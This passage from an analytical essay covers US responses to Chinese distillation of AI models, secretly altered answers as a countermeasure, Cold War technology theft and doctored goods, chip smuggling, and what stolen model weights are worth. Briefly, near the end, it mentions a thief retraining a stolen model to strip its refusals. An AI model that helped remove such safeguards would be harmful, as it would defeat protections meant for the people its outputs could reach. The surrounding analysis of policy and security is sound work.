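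The threats came well before any penalty. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 23 July Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which restricts a foreign organisation's access to American technology. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Washington had put no company on the list for distillation by mid-October. A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill, which lapses if it does not become law before the new Congress meets in January. Another bill, introduced in October, would only have a federal standards agency define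 distillation attacks and publish voluntary advice (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*).

On 23 November the US government put a Singapore-based unit of Alibaba on the Entity List. The stated reason was the risk that it would divert advanced chips (quoted in Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). Alibaba denied ever diverting any. The other measures described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also concern chips and rented computing. At the start of December there was still no publicly known American sanction for distillation. Trump met Xi twice that autumn, which may have made the administration reluctant to punish well-known Chinese companies. Chip limits do affect distillation indirectly, since a copier needs chips to train on the model's answers.

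### Altered answers as a defence

The agencies advised AI companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers so that the copied material is worth less, which companies can do without waiting for Congress. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists some of the methods. A company can shorten the reasoning, vary the style, or reach a correct answer by different routes. It can also switch suspects to a weaker model without telling them. Once it confirms that an account belongs to a copier, it can secretly alter the answers.

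This is a mild form of supplying a thief with faulty goods, as the CIA is said to have done to Soviet technology buyers in the Farewell affair. Most of the methods make the answers less useful rather than false. Still, a company that secretly corrupts a rival's training material is committing minor sabotage, here on its government's advice. Unlike the victims of most sabotage, the rival can avoid the damage if it stops copying.

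Copiers can also check the answers they receive by running a program or verifying a mathematical result, and the agencies themselves report that Chinese companies test answers for signs of countermeasures. A shallow explanation that reaches the right result is harder to catch. Even if a countermeasure works, the copier may switch to another model. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model because of the safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model.

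The greater difficulty is that altered answers may reach honest users. Resellers mix copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers, and some use access keys stolen from legitimate companies. Suppose a service answers a billion requests a day, of which three million come from a copier, roughly Alibaba's reported peak. Its detector catches 80 percent of the copier's requests and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else's. The service then alters 2.4 million answers to the copier and about a million to honest users, so honest users receive about three in ten of the altered answers.

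A customer who receives a slightly worse answer may unknowingly put faulty code into a product or publish a misleading test of the model, whereas one whose account is blocked knows about it and can complain. The agencies advise companies to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's answers, but this protects only people the company already knows about. Blocking, identity checks and hiding the model's reasoning from everyone are less deceptive, and Anthropic's published defences consist mainly of these. None of them fully stops copiers who buy records of genuine customers' conversations, because the company can spoil those records only by giving its own customers worse answers.

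## Chips and chipmaking: theft, smuggling and doctored goods

A company that steals or distils a model still needs chips to run it, and chips are far harder to copy than software. Nvidia and a few rivals design AI processors, mostly with software from three firms (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens). Most of the designs go to TSMC, which prints the circuits onto silicon with ASML's lithography machines. Other plants add the memory and assemble the servers. Few firms can do any of these steps because each takes huge investment and decades of tacit knowledge. A leading-edge factory can cost more than $20 billion, and a newcomer has to pay for it while most of its early chips are still faulty. ASML's most advanced machines make extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second with a laser, and the company took about two decades to turn that idea into a product.

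A state that can neither make chips or chipmaking equipment nor buy them legally can try to get them through a middleman. The supplier's government can stop the shipment, or alter the goods and let them through.

### Line X and CoCom

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, in January 1950 to keep militarily useful technology from communist countries, as the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) recounts. Members agreed on a list of restricted goods, but each government licensed and policed its own exporters.

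In 1970 the KGB created Directorate T to collect Western science and technology, with an operating arm called Line X. In *Duping the Soviets*, an article for the CIA's journal, Gus Weiss recalls that about a third of a 100-member Soviet agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

Most of the work was more bureaucratic. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes how a weapons design bureau would ask for a particular machine or document. The Military Industrial Commission, which ran Soviet arms development, then approved the request, set a budget and assigned the job to the KGB, military intelligence or the trade ministry. A second programme bought production-line equipment in bulk through Western traders who falsified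 licences, misdescribed the goods or invented a buyer in a permitted country. The Pentagon counted more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment that reached the Soviet Union over about ten years, some of them legally. It also counted more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that took part in illegal sales.

One West German trader, Richard Mueller, reportedly had more than 75 front companies. According to the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, two of his fronts bought seven large American computers for the Soviet Union. Swedish and West German officials seized much of the shipment in 1983, but some of it got through. Customs officers rarely catch such shipments by inspection, because they have too much trade to check and are reluctant to open sealed goods in transit without strong evidence. American officials once caught a computer on its way to a Line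 X front company and replaced it with sandbags and a rude note.

Estimates of how often Line X succeeded differ. Weiss says it met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements. The National Academies put the figure at 50 percent for 1976 to 1980, and the Pentagon says the wider Soviet programme met about a third of its requests each year. The last two figures are compatible, since unmet requests stayed on the list and could be met later. All three figures come from Soviet reports whose writers had reason to exaggerate to their superiors.

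### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

In the most notorious breach of CoCom's rules, which involved no theft, a Soviet trade organisation with KGB connections wanted machines that could cut smoother, quieter submarine propellers. It approached a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow, and that company approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes the rest of the deal.

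In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four milling machines, each two storeys high and able to control nine axes of movement at once. Export rules barred machines with three or more axes, so the company told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model to help a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls and told its government that they were for less sophisticated machinery. Under a 1983 deal, Toshiba Machine sold four five-axis machines disguised as drilling machines. The two sets cost about $28 million.

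An employee of the trading company may have exposed the scheme by writing to CoCom after trying to blackmail his colleagues. In another account, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the change back to the sale. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost the company an estimated $100 million or more. A Tokyo court convicted the company and two executives only over parts and software they supplied afterwards. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* explains that the three-year limit for prosecuting the original sale had run out.

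Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ran from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range so wide that nobody can have known the true figure. Toshiba, which had an obvious interest in playing down the damage, claimed that the Soviets already had comparable French equipment (Los Angeles Times, *Toshiba*). If they did, the damage would be smaller.

The National Academies' report explains why eight machines could still matter. It argues that diverting a few units of a product usually has little military significance, except for "keystone" equipment that a buyer can use to manufacture other things. That category would include a lithography machine but not AI chips. A developer needs thousands of chips and has to replace them every few years, so a smuggler has to keep supplying them.

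### The Farewell affair

Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated the material that Line X collected, volunteered to spy for France. Years earlier in Paris, a man named Prévost, who worked with French counter-intelligence, had helped him hide an embarrassing incident from Soviet officials, according to Oleson (2024) in *Farewell Dossier*. Vetrov, whom the French codenamed Farewell, supplied about 4,000 KGB documents, including the names of more than 200 Line X officers abroad and lists of what Moscow still wanted. President Mitterrand told Ronald Reagan about him in July 1981.

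In January 1982 Weiss, then on Reagan's National Security Council staff, suggested to CIA director William Casey that the agency supply the items on the Soviet list in versions that would pass inspection and fail later. He thought the plan would work even if a double agent exposed it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything Line X had collected. By his account, doctored chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went onto a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The CIA also told its allies about the Line X officers. The allies expelled or exposed about 200 officers and sources, and Line X collapsed in Europe.

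Weiss proposed the operation, so he had reason to present it as a triumph. He says the Soviets never detected it, which would leave no Soviet complaints to check his account against. Still, he was in a position to know, and the CIA published his article. The programme of doctored goods probably existed, but how much damage it did is much less certain.

The famous explosion is a separate claim from a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, another former member of Reagan's staff. In his account, the Soviets obtained pipeline software that the CIA had programmed to malfunction. After a delay, the software reset pumps and valves until the pressure burst the welds, causing a "huge explosion" in Siberia in the summer of 1982 (The Moscow Times, *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*).

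Vasily Pchelintsev, who ran the KGB office in the Tyumen region at the time, called this rubbish. In The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, he said he knew of only one gas explosion there that year, near Tobolsk in April. A government commission blamed poor construction. The builders had left out a bend to let the pipe expand and weights to hold it down in the marshy ground. The pipe rose, expanded during the warm day and snapped in the cold night. Nobody was hurt, and workers replaced the damaged sections within a day. The pipeline did not supply Western Europe.

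A KGB veteran is not a neutral witness either, but his account gives a date, a place and a mechanism that investigators could check. Weiss mentions turbines but no explosion, although he lists the programme's successes with some pride. The dates also fit badly, because if Reed meant the April blast, the CIA had only about three months after Weiss's proposal to write the software, get it to the KGB and wait for engineers to install it. In 2013 Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* reported finding no primary documents on the explosion and relied largely on Reed. No public evidence since then has confirmed Reed's story, so it should not count as a precedent for destroying infrastructure with doctored software.

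### Crypto AG, the routers and the pagers

The evidence for other doctored goods is better. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed, from the agencies' internal histories, that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies had it weaken the machines it sold to many customers so that they could read the messages. In the 1980s Crypto machines accounted for roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The German service sold its share in the 1990s, and the CIA stayed involved until 2018. The Soviet Union and China, the two governments whose messages Washington most wanted to read, suspected the company's Western ties and never bought from it.

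A supplier's help is useful for doctoring equipment, but a state can manage without it. A 2010 NSA document, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, described how the agency intercepted routers and servers on their way to foreign customers. Its staff opened the boxes at a secret site, installed surveillance implants, resealed the boxes and sent them on. Cisco, whose boxes appeared in a photograph, said it had not known about the interceptions.

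On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon and Syria, most of them in the hands of Hezbollah members, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The attacks killed about 40 people, including children, and injured some 3,000. Israel had hidden explosives in the pagers' batteries and sold the pagers to Hezbollah through front companies, under a Taiwanese brand. Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, acknowledged in November that he had approved the operation. Hezbollah had turned to pagers because it feared that Israel could track its mobile phones. Israeli officials told The Washington Post that the group had taken some of the pagers apart without finding the explosives.

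Each of these operations depended on knowing who would receive the goods. Crypto AG sold secure machines to some buyers and weakened ones to others, and Israel built its pagers for a single customer. It would be much riskier to alter a chip that the manufacturer also sells to American companies and the Pentagon.

### Leaks from ASML and TSMC

In July 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a former employee of ASML and the chipmaker NXP to three years in prison for passing technical information to a contact in Russia. Prosecutors said he had also been in touch with the FSB, the Russian security service, according to IO+'s *Industrial espionage* (2026). This alleged link is the clearest sign of a state's involvement in the recent chip cases. In 2019 an American court awarded ASML $845 million against XTAL, a company founded by former employees who had taken ASML's software. Dutch reporters linked XTAL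 to the Chinese government, but ASML's chief executive denied that his company was the victim of a national conspiracy.

Taiwan's best-known case involves a company from a friendly country, Japan. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the Taiwanese branch of Tokyo Electron, which sells chipmaking equipment to TSMC. From 2023 to 2025 he asked engineers he had worked with at TSMC for secrets that would help Tokyo Electron improve its etching machines and win more orders. UDN's *台積電洩密案／台灣東京威力行銷主管湮滅證據 獲緩刑3年定讞* reports that the engineers opened confidential files on their work laptops in meeting rooms, at their homes and in a Japanese-style pub, and photographed the files or let Chen do so.

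All the sentences are now final:

| Defendant | Part in the case | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Asked for the files | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh | TSMC engineer who supplied files on its newest process; denied guilt | 6 years |
| Wu Ping-chun | TSMC engineer who supplied files | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping | TSMC engineer who supplied files | 2 years |
| Lu Yi-yin | Tokyo Electron manager who deleted evidence | 10 months, suspended |
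| Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese branch | Failed to supervise Chen Li-ming | NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), suspended if it pays TSMC and the treasury that sum |

Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* reports that the secrets covered 2-nanometre and 14-nanometre processes. UDN gives the second as 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nanometres, which must be right, because 14-nanometre chips are about a decade old. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the 2-nanometre technology reached anyone else. Taiwan prosecuted the case under its National Security Act, but the motive was commercial, as a supplier wanted to sell more machines.

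China's most important target is EUV lithography, because the United States has blocked ASML from selling it the machines since 2019. In December 2025 Reuters reported, based on unnamed sources, that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had finished a prototype early that year. It filled most of a factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Some of the engineers worked under false names, and recruiters had offered signing bonuses of $420,000 and more. Hiring experienced people is legal in itself, and a former employee can bring years of tacit knowledge without copying a file.

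In June 2026 Bloomberg's *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it’s concerned China may have top chip tool* reported that Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, had told ASML that one of its EUV machines might already be in China. ASML answered that it knew the location of all 340 machines it had made, including 26 that were out of use. American officials declined to show Bloomberg any proof. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* reported that people briefed on the allegation called it "unverified" but "not unfounded". The Dutch government was not investigating it in early July. It is more plausible that China obtained a few diverted components than a whole machine. Each machine is as large as a school bus and needs constant attention from ASML's engineers, whose help China would have to do without.

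### Smuggled chips and hidden trackers

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Smugglers responded with much the same methods as Line X's traders. A company in Singapore or Malaysia orders servers, declares itself the final user and sends them on. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Its workers replaced Nvidia's labels with an invented brand's. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with diverting servers to China. They alleged the group had set up thousands of dummy servers to fool inspectors.

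Nobody knows exactly how many AI chips are smuggled into China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing in 2025 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would equal 6 to 14 percent of the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimated for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025. That would be enough to train a large model, but far too little to match the American industry.

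The Soviet government commissioned most of its own smuggling, whereas the public evidence on AI chips mostly shows private traders supplying Chinese companies for profit. The Financial Times reported that Chinese customs officers even cracked down on Nvidia imports in late 2025 because Beijing wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. American policy has changed too. On the day prosecutors announced the $160 million case, Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of the chips involved, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. The US government still continued enforcement, in part by blacklisting companies, which does not require proof in court. In November 2026 it blacklisted the Alibaba unit in Singapore and Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of an investigation into Nvidia smuggling.

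Reuters reported in August 2025 that American investigators had also hidden location trackers in the packaging of some servers with Nvidia and AMD chips, and sometimes inside the servers, when they suspected that the buyer would divert them. According to one court filing, one smuggling suspect warned another to check a shipment for trackers.

A tracker only reports a location, and no public evidence shows that American agencies have put anything more harmful into AI hardware. But an agency that can open a server to hide a tracker could hide something else there. Smuggled goods are especially vulnerable to tampering because they pass through many hands and the buyer can't ask the manufacturer to verify them.

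### Suspicion without proof

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors (hidden means of access) in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American experts who said Nvidia could already track its chips and shut them down remotely, but it published no evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or "kill switches".

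The suspicion had some basis. In May 2025 members of Congress had proposed requiring exported AI chips to report their location. A year earlier, Bloomberg had reported that ASML could remotely disable the machines it had sold to TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. And because Nvidia sold the H20 mainly in China, a flaw in it would have done little harm to American customers. But the regulator acted about two weeks after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, when Beijing had a commercial reason to discourage them. The regulator may have both believed the accusation and found it useful.

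Nvidia cannot settle the matter, because a modern AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors and a buyer cannot inspect them all. A government therefore has to decide without knowing. Buying at home makes sense when

probability of a hidden flaw × damage if someone uses it > extra cost of domestic supply

Suppose domestic chips would cost a country an extra $1 billion, and a wartime shutdown would do $50 billion of damage. The country should buy at home if it puts the chance of a usable flaw in foreign chips above 2 percent. After Crypto AG and the pagers, an official could easily believe the risk is that high, even if no doctored AI chip had ever been found.

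China and the United States have both acted on such suspicions. In 2023 China barred the American memory maker Micron from important infrastructure after a security review whose evidence it did not publish. Reuters reported in November 2025 that China had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. In the American case, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had hidden tiny spy chips on Super Micro's server boards. Apple, Amazon and Super Micro denied it, and nobody has publicly produced such a board. Congress still passed a law in 2022 that will bar federal agencies from buying equipment with chips from three Chinese manufacturers, starting in December 2027.

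Distrust is only one reason for these measures, and probably not the main one for China, which would need its own chips anyway as long as Washington can cut off the supply. Trade also continues despite the distrust. China still accounted for about a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, through older lithography machines that it cannot yet replace. Beijing can cut off supplies too. kdwalmsley, in the newsletter *Chip Wars Update*, reports that China put a German company on its export-control list after finding that it used Chinese rare earths in coating materials for ASML's machines. That company now has a reason to look for another source, even if it never doubted the quality of China's materials.

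## What stolen technology is worth

Thieves have obtained fighter designs, chipmaking machines and AI companies' files, but a successful theft does not always help the thief's country catch up with its rival. That country still has to understand the stolen material, make something with it, and finish before the victim moves on to something better. Espionage probably saved the Soviet bomb programme two to three years. China's C919 airliner, by contrast, still flies with a Western engine after years of alleged hacking.

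### Tacit knowledge and the bomb

Stolen plans do not convey tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of bomb programmes and designers' recollections to argue that such knowledge is crucial to nuclear weapons. Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb* quotes their definition of explicit knowledge, which is what people can put into words or symbols and pass on in "written documents or computer files". Tacit knowledge mostly passes between people who work together, so a country without people who have it must work it out again.

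The Manhattan Project's physicists expected producing plutonium and enriched uranium to be the hard part, and turning them into a bomb to be simple. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi repeat Edward Teller's recollection that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised him not to join Los Alamos because the work would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

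Skill that exists only in people can also die out. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented" if the designers retired without training successors. A government that wanted the weapons again would be in much the same position as one that had stolen the documents: it would have them, but would still need to reinvent part of the weapon.

This may overstate the obstacle. In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published information. By 1967 they had an implosion design that the laboratory's experts considered credible. Nobody built it, so the experiment did not test machining and assembly, where experience may matter most.

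Some British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, so Britain had people with the tacit knowledge. It still needed nearly six years from its decision to build a bomb, in January 1947, to its first test, and much of that time went on producing plutonium. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* includes money, processing plants and institutions that can manage a large construction project among the things a country needs for a bomb. A spy can't supply those, however well the designers document their work.

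### Why weapons became harder to copy

Around 1900 a rising power could copy the best foreign weapons within a few years. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, give the example of Japan, whose navy in 1905 consisted mostly of British-made warships. By 1913 Japan had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

Gilli and Gilli argue that copying beats inventing only if the copier can acquire the necessary industry and skills fairly easily and the inventor's know-how spreads fairly fast. They think weapons have become so complex that they rarely meet either condition. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 has 5.6 million.

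Complexity grows faster than the number of parts, because any part may interfere with any other. A machine with n parts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts, or about 45,000 pairs for 300 parts and 45 billion for 300,000. In most pairs, the parts never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do. Stolen drawings are of limited help. Mauro Gilli said in an interview (Gady, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, 2019) that the drawings may be out of date or may not explain how to make a particular material, and that an impurity in a turbine blade can cause a disaster.

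The article's main evidence is that Imperial Germany quickly matched the Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906, whereas China struggled to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter, even with the help of hacking, foreign investment and trade. Two cases that differ in so many ways can't establish a general rule. Germany also started with strong industry. British battleships of the time had armour made by a process that the German firm Krupp had developed, so Germany may have caught up quickly because it had little to learn.

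Mauro Gilli told Gady that experience takes time to build, however much a government wants the result. He was answering what he said was the most common objection, that a determined government will find a way. China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, yet its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. The objection has since proved partly right, because China has replaced the Russian engines in its J-20 stealth fighter with Chinese ones and built the plane in large numbers, though this took most of four decades.

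Other critics accept that China is behind but dispute how much that matters. According to the Gillis in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the political scientist Robert Farley pointed out that China trails the United States in stealth but is ahead of everyone else. *Arming the Eagle Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), by MITRE, an American research organisation that works for the government, attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to the absorption of foreign technology. Absorption includes legal purchases, so theft accounts for only part of this gain. Still, a country can gain a good deal from foreign designs without catching up with their owner.

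Software may be an exception to the Gillis' argument. They quote Emily Goldman and Richard Andres, who claimed that computer and software capabilities are easier to imitate than older military technology because they do not need a huge industry. They also quote Michael Horowitz, who warned that technology shared with civilian firms could become "lootable". The Gillis disagree, and the F-35 is evidence for their view, since its software is useful only as part of a plane that few countries could build. But an AI model depends much less on the machine that runs it.

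### The Stasi's informants

Individual weapons are poor evidence of what espionage does for a whole economy. Glitz and Meyersson (2020) studied that question in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, using the database in which the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, recorded technical material from its informants in the West. Their earlier working paper (2017) counted 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Half of the informants delivered no more than four items each, while a source at the East German embassy in Washington delivered 5,344. Companies submitted lists of what they wanted, and the Stasi opened a branch office inside the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena.

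Keywords in the database allowed Glitz and Meyersson to assign 151,627 of the items to 16 industrial sectors. For each sector in both Germanies, they calculated total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. In simplified form, they then estimated:

change in the West–East productivity gap over the next three years = ρ × (items received in the past three years ÷ the sector's output) + other influences

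The other influences include patent applications, the initial gap, and lasting differences between sectors and between years. The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity, so a negative ρ means that espionage narrowed it. The working paper's preferred estimate of ρ was −0.049. At that value, a typical variation in espionage, 1.4 more items per million euros of output, lowered West Germany's relative productivity by about 7 percent over three years.

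The Stasi might have spied most in sectors that were about to catch up anyway. To check, Glitz and Meyersson used only the differences in spying that came from where informants already worked in 1970, and found a somewhat larger effect. They also found that the stolen information generally did not predict productivity in 18 other Western countries, which had not received it. Both checks make it more likely that espionage caused the improvement.

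The published article concludes that without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the benefit at roughly 10 billion euros a year. According to the working paper, West German productivity in 1989 was still 2.89 times East Germany's, so East Germany had reached about 35 percent of the West German level and would have been at about 30 percent without its spies. The working paper's estimate of the effect was less than half the published one, so the size of the benefit is much less certain than its existence.

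About two-thirds of the assigned items concerned computers and electronics, yet East Germany fell further behind in that sector. West German productivity in the sector was 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. The working paper estimates that it would have been 6.6 times East Germany's without espionage.

Stolen information helped most where East Germany was already close to the West German level, presumably because its engineers could understand and use it. Where the gap was largest, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. A small part of the material seems to have produced most of the benefit. Of the items they assessed, Stasi evaluators rated only 2.8 percent "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect. But items rated low in value also seemed to help, while those rated "valuable" did not, so the ratings can't have been very reliable.

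Espionage displaced research at home. In the working paper, roughly every nine additional items were associated with one fewer East German patent application. Patents are an imperfect measure, because a company can hardly patent something it has stolen, but the historian Kristie Macrakis reached a similar conclusion from the Stasi's files. She judged the whole programme a failure because its secrecy conflicted with the openness that research needs. Glitz and Meyersson still find a net benefit after accounting for the lost patents. The security website OODA Loop quotes Meyersson as telling a reporter that espionage was "a way to keep up" but "not a strategy to become a world leader".

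The victim's loss may be quite different from the thief's gain. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2026) compiled 164 cases of espionage against American firms. China was the beneficiary in 80 percent of them. Victims' revenue and research spending fell by about 40 percent within five years of a successful theft, whereas failed attempts had no such effect. But Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that Chinese exporters gained market share.

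A loss of 40 percent is surprisingly large and may not be typical, since the most damaging thefts are probably the most likely to become public. Glitz and Meyersson found no harm to West German productivity, perhaps because East and West German firms rarely competed for the same customers. American and Chinese AI companies do compete. If Kao and Tadepalli are even roughly right, stealing from an AI company could not only help the thief but also slow the victim's research by reducing the income that pays for it.

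### Soviet copies of Western chips

East Germany's trouble with electronics was common across the Soviet bloc. In the 1960s Moscow adopted a policy of copying American chips. Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022) describes how an engineer brought a Texas Instruments chip back from the United States and Alexander Shokin, the minister responsible for electronics, gave him three months to reproduce it exactly. At the end of the decade, the Soviet Union and its allies agreed to base a common family of computers on IBM's System/360 instead of a Soviet design. This was useful because compatible machines could run programs that already existed in the West.

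Copies of stolen technology often worked, but they came late. IBM announced System/360 in 1964. Robotron, the East German firm that copied it, was making 80 to 100 computers a year by 1973, according to Glitz and Meyersson's working paper, but by then IBM had been selling the next generation for over two years. American engineers came to expect the copying. In the 1980s, a team at Digital Equipment Corporation etched a processor with a message in Russian about caring enough "to steal the very best".

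Copying chips became harder with each generation. Engineers can photograph a chip under a microscope and redraw its circuits, but they can't tell from the chip which temperatures, chemicals and routines produced it. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, which Japanese companies were already making. Informants delivered material in 1988, and that September the company presented a sample of its own chip to Erich Honecker, the East German leader. East Germany collapsed before the chip went into large-scale production.

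*How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (The Diplomat, 2017) argues that Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends. A copier that takes five years to reproduce a chip stays at least five years behind for as long as it only copies. Soviet chipmaking also failed because factories lacked pure materials and precise machines, and had no mass market of civilian customers to pay for each new generation. Samsung, too, started with an American design, licensed from Micron in 1983, but it could buy the machines legally, hire engineers with American experience and sell to the whole world. About a decade later it was the world's largest maker of memory chips.

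### Weights, methods and know-how

Model weights fit this record badly. They are explicit knowledge by MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition, because they are a computer file. But the file also contains the results of the tacit skill that went into training. A thief who runs the model gets those results without learning the skill.

The thief still needs compute to use a stolen model. An intelligence agency could probably run one for its own analysts on a modest number of chips, but offering it to millions of people would take many more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply, so running a stolen model would take chips from the thief's own models. The thief could also train the model further to remove its refusals, or distil it without the developer blocking its account.

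Training methods are more useful for later models. Suppose a stolen method halves the computing needed to reach a given result. The thief can then train every new model as if it had twice as many chips, until the method becomes public or something better replaces it. Records of failed experiments may be worth as much, because they save the thief from repeating expensive mistakes. As with earlier technologies, the thief has to adapt the method to different data, software and chips, and the documents may not explain why a step works. The Stasi data suggest that a few items in a large haul would be worth a great deal and most would be worth little, and that a thief close to the frontier benefits most. Leading Chinese AI developers are far closer to their American rivals than East Germany's electronics industry was to West Germany's.

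Know-how about infrastructure most resembles the older cases. It includes knowing how to make chips and how to keep tens of thousands of them working together for months. As with jet engines, small faults can ruin the result, and much of the skill comes from experience. The files that Linwei Ding took from Google partly contained this kind of know-how. A company in China would have had to adapt them to different hardware, and an engineer who had run such a system might have been more useful to it than the files.

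### A head start of a few months

The simplest measure of what stolen weights are worth is time:

head start = months until the thief could run an equal model anyway − months to steal the weights − months to get them running

Suppose a thief is eight months behind the leading developer. Once the leader finishes a model, the thief needs three months to obtain it and one more to get it running. The thief then has the model 8 − 3 − 1 = 4 months before its own researchers would have built an equal one. The leader keeps advancing in the meantime, so the thief is still four months behind when it first runs the stolen model, and it would have to keep stealing new models to stay that close.

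The theft is worth less if the thief can download something equally good. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In the example, a four-month lag means that an equally good open model would appear in the same month that the thief got the stolen one running. If the open model also takes a month to set up, the thief has gained one month from three months of risky work.

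The average may be misleading, however. Analyses on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag at six to seven months in cyber capabilities (October 2026) and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly (September 2026). The AI newsletter Interconnects adds that standard tests run models without the software that developers train them to use for programming. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests may understate the lag by almost a factor of two.

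The result also depends on how quickly the thief works. All of these cases use invented times for the theft and one month to set up any model obtained from someone else:

| Best alternative to the stolen model | When the alternative is running | Time needed for the theft | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief's own model | Month 8 | 3 months | 4 months |
| An open model with the average lag | Month 5 | 3 months | 1 month |
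| An open model for hacking | Months 7–8 | 3 months | 3–4 months |
| The thief's own model, after a quick theft | Month 8 | 1 month | 6 months |
| The thief's own model, after a slow theft | Month 8 | 7 months | None |

A short head start is worth more if the model speeds up AI research. If the stolen model lets the thief's researchers work 50 percent faster for four months, they do six months' work and keep the extra two months of progress after the model is out of date. With a speed-up of 10 percent, they gain only about 12 days. The real gain would probably be smaller, because researchers also need chips for experiments, which a better model does not supply. The leader also has the model for four months longer than the thief and benefits from the same speed-up. If that doubles the pace of progress at the frontier, a four-month lag represents as much progress as an eight-month lag did before,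 and a stolen model goes out of date sooner.

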